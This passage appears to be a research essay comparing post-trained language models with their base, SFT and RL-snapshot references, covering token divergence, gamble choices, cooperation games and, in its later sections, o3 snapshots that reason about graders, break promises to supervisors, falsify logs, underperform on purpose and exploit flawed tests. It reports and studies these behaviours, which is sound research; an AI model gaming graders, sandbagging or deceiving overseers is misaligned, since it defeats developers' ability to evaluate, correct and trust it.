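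In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided the automatic match. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and no SFT, which raised its success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They built a hybrid that used the RL-trained model's top token where the two models disagreed and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The hybrid scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain with only 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model. Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained around 250 borrowed tokens. The base model's own answers were only about half as long, so the borrowed tokens also changed what it wrote between them.

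The hybrid also bears on Yue and colleagues' finding. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model, so it kept most of the gain in single attempts while losing less breadth. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL merely makes the base model more likely to give the answers it already favors. They sampled whole answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favors the most likely ones. This raised accuracy on the MATH problems from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the RL-trained model's 84.4%, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Long answers are hard to sample this way, so the test may understate what such sharpening could do.

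*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) measured departures on the trained model's own text, as KL divergence requires, but used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two. It can't exceed 1 bit per token, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average. For two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in one and more than 98% in the other. The method with looser limits on each update and no KL penalty changed more positions and sometimes overturned choices that the base model had been confident about. Both versions changed most at the start of an answer, and the changes grew somewhat again at the end. *ReMiT* (2026) found a similar pattern on fixed sentences, with modest differences in log-probability for most tokens and large ones for a few.

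Sparse changes can still add up to a large total. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the text sampled from the trained model. Suppose a model's answers are 6,500 tokens long and diverge from the base at 2% of positions, by an average of 0.5 bits at those positions. The average over all tokens is 0.01 bits, but the total for the whole answer is 65 bits. By comparison, the base model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment answered AIME problems correctly 10% of the time, so a correct answer corresponds to only 3.3 bits (−log₂ 0.1). One could describe such a model as barely changed or as very far from its base, depending on whether one counts tokens, whole answers or successes.

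Supervised fine-tuning changes many more tokens. When the Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned the same base model on examples, the divergence was spread throughout the answer and far fewer positions stayed near zero. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where SFT removed much of the base's variety and reinforcement learning applied directly to the base removed little. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar pattern on a quite different task, asking base and post-trained models whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Post-training on average made their answers worse at telling the two apart, and in the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during SFT. The pattern doesn't always hold, since DPO took 23 points of variety from the Instruct line, and nobody has yet run this token-level comparison across every stage of a lineage like Olmo 3's. But these results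 suggest that using the SFT model as the reference, as is usual, leaves out the stage that changed the most tokens.

### The base model's answers depend on the prompt

A figure measured against "the base model" also depends on the prompt, since a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023), an early paper on the subject, took answers from Llama 2's chat model and ranked each token by its probability under the base model, a forerunner of the 2026 comparisons. It also explored getting assistant-like behavior from a base model through the prompt alone. As Laubrock summarizes the resulting view, a suitable prompt or a few good examples can produce much of what a fully post-trained model does.

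The difficulty remains for anyone who uses the base model as a reference. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) gave three small base models two worked examples before each GSM8K question. After answering, the models kept inventing and answering further questions until they ran out of space. The scoring rule took the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also counted how often the first one was right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last answer was right in 20% of cases, and in another 41% the first was right but the last was not. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. A correct answer is worth 2.3 bits against the base as scored, but only 0.7 bits if the base is credited with both kinds of success. The other two models, from the Llama and Gemma families, had much less to gain from stopping and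 had to learn more of the task itself.

A single word can also change the reference. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model regularly began its AIME answers with "Alright". When they made the base model start with the same word and then continue on its own, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RL. Measured against this reference, a correct answer counts for 2.9 bits instead of 3.3. The forced word can be seen as a better prompt for the base model or as a piece of the trained model's behavior added to the reference, and the experiment can't show which reading is right.

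The prompt may sometimes account for most of a result. Karouzos and colleagues list the base model as right in 1.6% of attempts on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, which would make a correct program worth 6 bits. Elsewhere in the paper, they give its HumanEval accuracy as 18%, which would lower that to 2.5 bits. The same model solved 24% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. One RL-Zero model trained on code reached 66.5% on HumanEval, but its MBPP score hardly changed, so it may have learned mostly the expected format.

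Sampling settings add a smaller effect. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and they found the base's outputs 11% less varied at 0.6 than at 1.0. If they had sampled the base at 1.0, Think would have kept about a third of the base's variety instead of 38%.

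Post-trained models also depend on their prompts. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip its written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%. The variety of its outputs doubled on summaries of Reddit posts but stayed about the same on most tasks, which they take as evidence that training had narrowed the answers themselves.

Studies handle the effect of prompt format in different ways. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which favors whichever model was trained on that format. Sullivan and Koller kept the prompt fixed and changed the scoring. Comparing next-token probabilities on shared text avoids much of the problem, because a base model that has just read half a worked solution will usually continue it. The exception is the opening tokens, where the Qwen Pilot Team found the largest divergence. Worked examples in the prompt bring the base model closer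 to an SFT model, since both have then seen what a good answer looks like. Researchers who report optimization against a base model would therefore do well to give figures for both a plain prompt and the best prompt they could find.

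## Released checkpoints: choices about money and cooperation

Gambles test more directly than school mathematics whether a model maximizes, because anyone can work out the expected payoff of each option and check whether the model picks the higher one. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices between gambles to 20 language models, including six intermediate checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, and to 360 people in the United States. They compared both groups with an idealized agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. That agent is a strict maximizer, so it provides a fixed standard that doesn't depend on any reference model.

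### Three pairs of gambles

The test uses only three pairs of options.

| Option A | Expected payoff | Option B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as a choice between losses, where the better option has the smaller expected loss. Ge and colleagues either stated the odds, as in the table, or showed a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes sampled from those odds. They also swapped the order of the options and varied the kind of explanation they asked for. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one 10 times.

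The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer's. Conversational models from the same companies had correlations below 0.5 with the maximizer and often changed their answers when the order of the options changed. The people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximizer's, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles where people tend not to maximize expected payoff. No model from the major companies had a correlation above 0.42 with the people's choices. A reasoning model can therefore look very close to a maximizer and unlike a person on the same questions.

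### Decisiveness at each stage of Olmo 3

To describe these choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula from the psychology of risk:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is how much the chooser values an option, and β, the decisiveness, sets how reliably the chooser takes the option it values more. A β near zero makes the choice close to a coin flip. Two other parameters shape u. σ sets the attitude to risk, which is neutral at 1 and risk-seeking above it, and γ sets how the chooser treats probabilities, with 1 meaning it takes them at face value. The formula has separate β values for gains and losses, and the fitting procedure kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000.

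Suppose payoffs are scaled so that the largest is 1, and a chooser values option A 0.01 more than option B. The chooser picks A 55% of the time if its decisiveness is 21.7, 96% of the time if it is 309, and 99.995% of the time if it is 1,000. A model that always picks A therefore shows 0.85 bits of optimization against a reference with a decisiveness of 21.7, but almost none against one with a decisiveness of 1,000, because that reference also picks A almost every time.

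The table gives the fitted decisiveness for the Olmo 3 checkpoints, with the value for gains before the value for losses.

| Checkpoint | Stated odds | Past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think-SFT | 1,000 and 509 | 21.7 and 10.6 |
| 7B Think-DPO | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 824 |
| 7B Think (after RL) | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 466 |
| 7B Instruct-SFT | 309 and 130 | 1.41 and 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct-DPO | 320 and 142 | 2.86 and 0.07 |
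| 7B Instruct (after RL) | 215 and 121 | 4.80 and 1.29 |
| 32B Think-SFT | 1,000 and 1,000 | 418 and 355 |
| 32B Think-DPO | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 563 |
| 32B Think (after RL) | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 235 |

With stated odds, the smaller Think-SFT model is already at the cap for gains and halfway to it for losses, so DPO and reinforcement learning seem to add little. With past outcomes, DPO raises the same model from 21.7 to 1,000 for gains and from 10.6 to 824 for losses. If Think-SFT is the reference, the stated odds would suggest that later training hardly mattered, while the past outcomes would suggest that it made the model's noisy choices nearly deterministic. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning and suggested that SFT accounts for most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. That fits the results with stated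 odds better than it fits the smaller Think model's choices from past outcomes.

Training can also reduce decisiveness, as the Instruct line shows. Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT but is less decisive in both formats. Further training raises its decisiveness on past gains from 1.41 to 4.80. The final Instruct model therefore looks more decisive than Instruct-SFT but much less decisive than Think-SFT.

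### Problems with the fitted numbers

The cap at 1,000 hides any growth beyond it. Such growth would be hard to detect anyway, because 10 answers per question are too few to distinguish a model that errs once in a thousand choices from one that errs once in a million.

Comparing decisiveness between models whose other parameters differ is also risky. Instruct-SFT's fitted parameters are 0.88 for attitude to risk and 0.80 for treatment of probabilities. With each pair scaled so that its largest payoff is 1, these values make the two options in every pair nearly tied, so even with a decisiveness of 309 the model takes the less valued option at least about one time in five. Think-SFT's parameters for past outcomes leave wider gaps, of up to 0.05, so its much lower decisiveness of 21.7 implies roughly equally firm preferences.

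The change from Think-SFT to Think-DPO on past outcomes remains after this correction. By the same calculation, the SFT model takes the option it values more between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the pair, and the DPO model does so over 90% of the time. A model that always took that option would therefore score 0.4 to 1 bit per choice measured against the SFT model. This estimate depends on how well the formula fits, and the formula fits Think-SFT's choices from past outcomes poorly.

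The "Corr" column in the paper's tables gives the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's choices. It does not measure how similar the model is to people or to the payoff maximizer. For the smaller Think model with past outcomes, the correlation rises from 0.61 after SFT to 0.96 after DPO and 1.00 after reinforcement learning, so the model became more predictable. A model that always chose the option with the biggest prize would be just as predictable, although it would take the lower expected payoff in the third pair.

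Three pairs are also too few to determine what a decisive model values. The finished Think model's fitted attitude to risk with stated odds is 1.33, which suggests a taste for risk. But when we put its parameters into the formula, the option with the higher expected payoff still has the higher value in all three pairs, as it would for a risk-neutral maximizer. For GPT-5.1, the best fit for the same parameter is 0.87, which suggests an aversion to risk, but the 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35 excludes that value. Many of the intervals for decisiveness have zero width, such as 309 to 309, more likely because the fitting procedure stayed where it started than because the data determine the value so exactly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters are hard to identify and recommend relying on broad comparisons.

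The study also didn't test any pretrained base model, so it can't show how much decisiveness SFT added. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of a base model and its post-trained counterpart, comparing the probability each model gave to a choice with how often people made it. The post-trained model matched people better in about two-thirds of the pairs on 1,001 choices between lotteries. It usually matched them better in one-shot games too, where its predictions were closer to a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. In games with many rounds, the base model matched people better almost ten times as often as the post-trained model did. These results measure agreement with people, so they can't replace the missing comparison with the payoff maximizer, but they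 show that repeated interaction can reverse the verdict of a one-shot test.

### Cooperation when models remember more

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven post-trained models play repeated games against copies of themselves. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. The follow-up, *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), examines at what stage of training this behavior appears. It covers seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT model and an "aligned" model further trained with preference or reward optimization. For Olmo 3, these are the 7-billion-parameter base, Instruct-SFT and Instruct-DPO models.

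One of the seven games is a public-goods game. Each player has one unit to keep or to put into a pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally among all players. With three players and a multiplier of 1.8, each unit in the pool returns 0.6 to every player, including its contributor. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.8, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But each player earns 0.4 more in that round by withholding, whatever the others do.

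Copies of one checkpoint played each game for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last 2 or the last 40. The prompt told them that another round would follow with 99% probability and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible in the long run. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of six games in which each player has two options. Going from 2 to 40 visible rounds lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points for base models, 8.1 for SFT models and 10.9 for aligned models. The aligned models' decline is 9.8 percentage points larger than the base models' but only 2.8 larger than the SFT models', a difference that could be due to chance. About 70% of the difference between the base and aligned models' declines had already appeared by the end of SFT.

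The public-goods results with 40 visible rounds depend on the reference model in the same way. The table gives the average contribution rate for four values of the return each player receives per unit contributed.

| Return per unit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| SFT | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Aligned | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% |

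Aligned models contribute 18 to 26 points less than base models but about as much as SFT models. However, the averages conceal large differences between lineages. These are the rates at a return of 0.6:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.9% | 34.4% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 37.7% | 26.9% |
| Zephyr | 47.9% | 55.9% | 90.5% |
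| InternLM2 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 17.7% | 56.3% | 52.9% |
| Olmo 3 | 10.1% | 7.6% | 13.4% |

Aligned models contribute less than their base in only three of the seven lineages, and in those three the base model contributes almost every time, whatever the return. SmolLM2's base model takes the cooperative action over 99% of the time in all five games where every player has the same two options. A fixed bias, such as favoring one action label, would produce this pattern regardless of whether the action was cooperative. Comparing an aligned model with a base that has such a bias partly measures the loss of the bias.

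Liu and colleagues also followed Nemotron-Cascade, whose base is Qwen3-8B, through seven checkpoints. These are its average cooperation rates over the six two-option games, on a slightly different set of payoffs:

| Checkpoint | Cooperation with 40 visible rounds | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.5% | −6.4 points |
| SFT | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | 55.9% | −11.7 |
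| Mathematics RL | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Code RL | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Software-engineering RL (final) | 54.3% | −10.4 |

The final model cooperates as often as the base model, 8 points more than the SFT model and 16 points more than the RLHF checkpoint. Someone who compared it only with the base model would conclude that post-training had left cooperation unchanged, although cooperation had fallen by 16 points and then recovered. The final model is still somewhat more sensitive to a longer history than the base model.

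### Why defecting is not the same as maximizing

Withholding always earns more within a single round, but the goal in the prompt was long-run points, so less cooperation is not necessarily a sign of more maximizing. Suppose the other two players contribute until somebody withholds, and never again after that. With a 99% chance of another round each time, a player can expect 100 rounds in all. Contributing every time earns 1.8 per round, or 180 in total. Withholding from the start earns 2.2 once and then 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, for 101.2. In this case, a player who maximizes its own long-run points contributes.

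Models also earn fewer points when they all defect. In the public-goods game, a group's contribution rate determines its average earnings. A group of three with a return of 0.6 earns about 1.47 per player per round at the base models' average rate in the table, and 1.31 at the SFT or aligned models' rate. Liu and colleagues found that SFT and aligned models earned fewer points than base models on average, in both this game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Measured by long-run points, post-training made these groups perform worse.

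This doesn't prove that individual models fail to maximize. If a model's partners never contribute, withholding is its best reply, so several perfect maximizers can get stuck defecting against each other. In self-play, the partners change whenever the checkpoint does, so we can't tell from the group's earnings whether a model chose poorly or replied well to partners that did.

Another *COOPSHIFT* test avoids this problem by giving every checkpoint the same invented record of past rounds and asking for a single decision. One prompt described the round as the last, and the other gave a 99% chance of another round and set a goal of earning long-run points. In a final public-goods round, a player who wants only its own points never contributes. Averaged over all stages, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the final round and 73.2% when another round was likely. Aligned models contributed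 3.9 percentage points less often when another round was likely, whereas a long-run maximizer would contribute more often with partners who might reciprocate.

A game about a shared resource gave a different result. Models held back from taking more than their share more often when the game would continue, and this difference grew with each stage of training, from 6 percentage points for base models to 14 for SFT models and 25 for aligned models. This looks more like long-run planning, but the prompt for the continuing game also explicitly mentions the long-run goal, so following instructions better would produce the same trend.

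Liu and colleagues then gave SFT and aligned models records saved from real public-goods games. Showing rather than hiding the records in a final round lowered contributions by an average of 16 points for SFT models and 12 for aligned models, though the effect on aligned models varied greatly between lineages. The records did not affect which action earned more in that round, so a player maximizing its own payoff would have withheld either way. The models were therefore at least partly reacting to how others had behaved.

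Post-trained models respond more to incentives than base models do. As the return per unit falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the fitted contribution rate drops by about 10 points for SFT and aligned models, compared with 3 for base models. This larger drop is not necessarily a sign of stronger optimization, because neither of two simple kinds of maximizer would change its contributions over this range. A player who cares only about the current round would never contribute. A patient player whose partners punish defection would always contribute, since even in the least favorable case, three players with a return of 0.4, withholding gains 0.6 once and then loses 0.2 in every later round.

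*The Memory Curse* gives further reason to separate defecting from maximizing. Its prompts also told the models to aim for long-run rewards, yet in two cases a model that was reasoning about its reward cooperated less and earned less. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, cooperated in 92% of decisions in a prisoner's dilemma when it could see 2 past rounds and in 21% when it could see 80. Its average reward fell from 189 to 114, where constant cooperation earns 200. In a game about trusting a partner with money, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated every time when it answered immediately, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward fell from 10 to 5.7.

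The same study found that models which kept cooperating wrote more about future rounds. To test whether thinking ahead sustains cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on reasoning about the long run, taken only from public-goods games. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across four games, three of which it had not trained on. This supports the idea, but 98% of the selected examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned simply to cooperate.

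The Traveler's Dilemma is the clearest counterexample to the idea that post-training leads models to defect. Two players each claim an amount of money. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus the same sum for the other. In one *COOPSHIFT* version, claims run from 2 to 9 and the bonus is 1.7. If both players claim 9, each receives 9, but a player who claims 8 against 9 receives 9.7. Each player therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. People often claim far more, as *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) notes when introducing its own experiments with the game.

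In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 past rounds visible, base models claimed about 40, SFT models 67 and aligned models 62, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible claim to 100 for the highest. If the score is closeness to the one-round equilibrium, the aligned models look less optimized than the base models in this game but more optimized in the public-goods game. If the score is the group's long-run earnings, the verdicts are probably reversed, because the two players in the Traveler's Dilemma together receive twice the lower claim, and higher claims usually raise it. The aligned models claimed slightly less than the SFT models, so the direction of the change in this game also depends on the reference model. Nemotron-Cascade again differs from the average, with its base model claiming about 58 and its SFT and aligned models about 25.

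## Snapshots taken during reinforcement learning

The Nemotron-Cascade checkpoints showed that a final model can match its base even though its behavior changed and then changed back during training. OpenAI has studied similar changes in o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, using checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. The model had not yet had any safety training, so the checkpoints differ only in how much reinforcement learning they had received.

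### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task describes. For example, a model may wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. An automated grader read the model's written reasoning and marked the samples that contained metagaming. OpenAI also tracked a narrower category, remarks that a task looks like a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Metagaming as a whole rose in evaluations of both ability and alignment, but remarks about alignment tests stayed at zero in the ability evaluations. In the alignment evaluations, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although the run did not train on alignment tasks. An alignment sample with such a remark therefore represents 5.6 bits of optimization against the early snapshot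 but only 2.3 bits against the late one.

Longer reasoning does not explain the rise. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The rise also depended on context. In a question-answering test, the prompt stated either that high scores would block the model's deployment or that low scores would. Remarks about being evaluated became much more common only when high scores would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

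Such remarks are hard to count. Late in the run, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A search for "grader" would have missed many cases, particularly in later snapshots. Reasoning about rewards also doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its interest in power, it considered more and more ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. The remarks show that the late snapshot differs from the early one, but not what the late one is trying to achieve.

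### One snapshot with two opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this more directly. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what graders reward, and they measured that dependence by changing the beliefs:

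1. Make two copies of the same snapshot.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, which imply that OpenAI's graders reward finishing the task at all costs while its leadership wants honesty.
3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same test, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its coding assignment only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

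| Snapshot | Documents imply that graders reward completion | Documents imply that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Suppose we compared the late snapshot only with the early one. The late snapshot breaks its promise more than twice as often with the first belief, but less than half as often with the second. Training therefore seems to have made it less honest in the first case and more honest in the second. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of the change, since it is positive in both cases (at least 0.69 and 0.11 bits, from these rates alone).

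Under both beliefs, the late snapshot usually did what it had learned graders reward, in 87% of attempts with the first and 91% with the second. The early snapshot did so in 40% and 76%, an average of 58%, which is not much better than chance. This is the kind of check Yudkowsky asked for, because the results could have contradicted the idea that the late snapshot pursues the grader's approval.

The comparison also uses an unusual reference, the same snapshot with the opposite belief. Both copies have the same abilities and habits, so these cannot easily explain why the copies differ. Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and follow it to please them. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

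The differences are more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise much less often than before the fine-tuning, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty. The late snapshot's 87% is close to its original rate. The log-falsification test showed the same pattern, with a small difference for the early snapshot and a large one for the late snapshot.

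To follow the change over four snapshots, Højmark and colleagues turned to harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Each snapshot needed 36 fine-tuned copies, which then wrote code in 14 different tests. The measure was a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f)

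Here f is a style feature, R is the share of outputs that have it, and logit p is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds keep growing when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, so they saturate less than plain percentages. The difference in promise-breaking, measured in log-odds, is 0.75 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with one belief as with the other in the early snapshot, and 68 times as high in the late one.

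On average across the 14 tests, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early to the late snapshot, with an estimated probability of essentially 100% that the increase was real. Differences among the other parties changed much less. But in one test, which combined coding with a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17%.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose tendencies they had some reason to know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the copy trained to please users came out slightly in favor of the grader in three of four tests. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding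 tasks. For one style feature, the grader's average advantage was 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. The extra training therefore added 53 points, but the unmodified model already favored the grader. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the advantage rose from only 2 points in the unmodified version to 15 in the cheating version.

A persistent habit could look like pursuit of reward. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* separates "reward-instilled reflexes", which continue after their original purpose has gone, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts. The late snapshot's rate of breaking promises dropped to 9% when it came to believe that graders reward honesty, which would not have happened if the behavior were a reflex. The essay accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but argues that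 many of the annoying behaviors users see in everyday work are closer to reflexes. This is compatible with the snapshot result, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and their tests resemble the tasks used in training.

Even if a model follows graders flexibly, the experiment does not show whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal. The experiment also covers only one training run of one model family, and mostly short programming tasks.

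### Production o3 against its own snapshots

OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the late snapshot, so the early and late snapshots are both natural references for the released model. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares all three on a simple conflict, in which the user asks for one kind of number and a stray hint in the prompt indicates that another kind earns reward. Across several wordings of the instructions, the late snapshot followed the hint more often than the early snapshot or production o3 did. As training went on, the model increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow a hint whose label meant something undesirable, such as "cost".

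Compared with the late snapshot, production o3 is much more obedient to the user because of safety training. A reader of the post remarked that production o3 scored lower than both snapshots. Someone who compared it with only the early snapshot would therefore see a modest improvement and would not know that the model had at one stage followed reward hints far more often.

Other tests give different verdicts. The table uses OpenAI's figures for the late snapshot and the production model.

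| Test | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, production | Misaligned actions, late snapshot | Misaligned actions, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Measured against the late snapshot, an honest report in the log test represents about 4.4 bits, so production o3 looks strongly optimized for honesty. The contrast with the early snapshot is smaller because metagaming rose during reinforcement learning before safety training reduced it, and production o3 can be at most 2.7 points above the early snapshot. In the test of deliberate underperformance, both stages changed the model in the same direction. Remarks about evaluation became more common during reinforcement learning, and metagaming more than doubled between the late snapshot and production, so production o3 is presumably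 even further from the early snapshot than from the late one.

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% in the late snapshot to 58.3% in production, so training after that snapshot seems to have hardly mattered. But if metagaming rose on this task during the run, as it did on average across the alignment tests, the production model would look greatly changed compared with the early snapshot.

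Safety training also makes the drop in the log test hard to interpret. OpenAI suggests that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its metagaming. The belief experiment could help distinguish these explanations because it measures actions rather than written reasoning, but Højmark and colleagues applied it only to snapshots from before safety training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that production o3 still exploited flawed tests in 11.8% of runs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

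### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Thaman's benchmark gives models tools and long tasks, such as analyzing logs or building a data pipeline. Models can complete each task honestly or take shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using information not meant to be part of the task. The benchmark records every command and uses a set of rules to flag runs that took a shortcut. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, 94% were correctly flagged. The sharpest contrast is between two DeepSeek models, V3 with an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero with 13.9%.

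Thaman describes V3 and R1-Zero as siblings that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Olmo's RL-Zero models have the same kind of lineage. The 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero therefore combines whatever reinforcement learning added with whatever V3's post-training removed. If the base model exploited the tasks 4% of the time, for example, reinforcement learning would have added about 10 percentage points and V3's post-training would have removed about 3. The benchmark has no figure for the base model, and a base model might struggle to use the tools at all. Thaman accordingly calls the comparison observational.

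The gap also depends on how hard the tasks are. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. The gap widened from 13 to 18 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 23 to less than 6. With V3 as the reference, the measure for an exploit fell from 7.4 bits to 4.7 because V3 itself exploited more often.

The overall difference is statistically solid, since the confidence intervals (0.1% to 2.6% for V3, 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero) are far apart. The breakdown by task type is less reliable. The paper reports V3 rates as low as 0.4% for a single type, which would require more than 200 runs of that type, but the sample it describes has fewer than 100.

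### Four pairs before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models in eight settings. Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that the developers or users did not intend, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. In each pair, the rate of specification gaming was 32% to 170% higher in the reasoning-trained model than in its reference. The average increase across pairs was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding ones. Developers had used many coding tasks in this training, so the models may have learned similar exploits during it. The models may also have generalized from ordinary reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

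The smallest increase, 32%, came from the pair with the closest reference. For Olmo 3, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Think model with Think-SFT, the earlier version it was trained from, which already wrote out its reasoning. Think-SFT had learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning-trained models in two other pairs. It may have inherited some of their tendency to exploit, which would make the effect of later training look smaller. The increase also includes the effect of DPO.

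The other three references did not reason at length. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the later model in each pair as trained from the earlier one, but this may not hold for DeepSeek, where they compare V3 with R1. R1-Zero branched off from the shared base before V3's post-training. If R1 did too, this pair also compares two branches from the same base. The increase from V3 to R1 was 56%, or about 0.6 bits, whereas Thaman's difference between V3 and R1-Zero is about 4.5 bits. The two studies used the same reference but different tasks and different trained models, so neither figure describes reinforcement learning at DeepSeek in general.

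### Longer reasoning, greater competence and weaker obedience

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models without reasoning training made too little progress in the complicated settings to exploit anything. With such a model as the reference, part of the increase in exploit rate reflects better skills rather than a greater tendency to exploit. This matters less for Thaman's pair, because V3 and R1-Zero completed similar shares of their tasks (77.8% and 81.2%). The belief experiment mostly avoids the problem by comparing copies of the same snapshot, although a more capable snapshot may also be better at applying what it learned from the documents.

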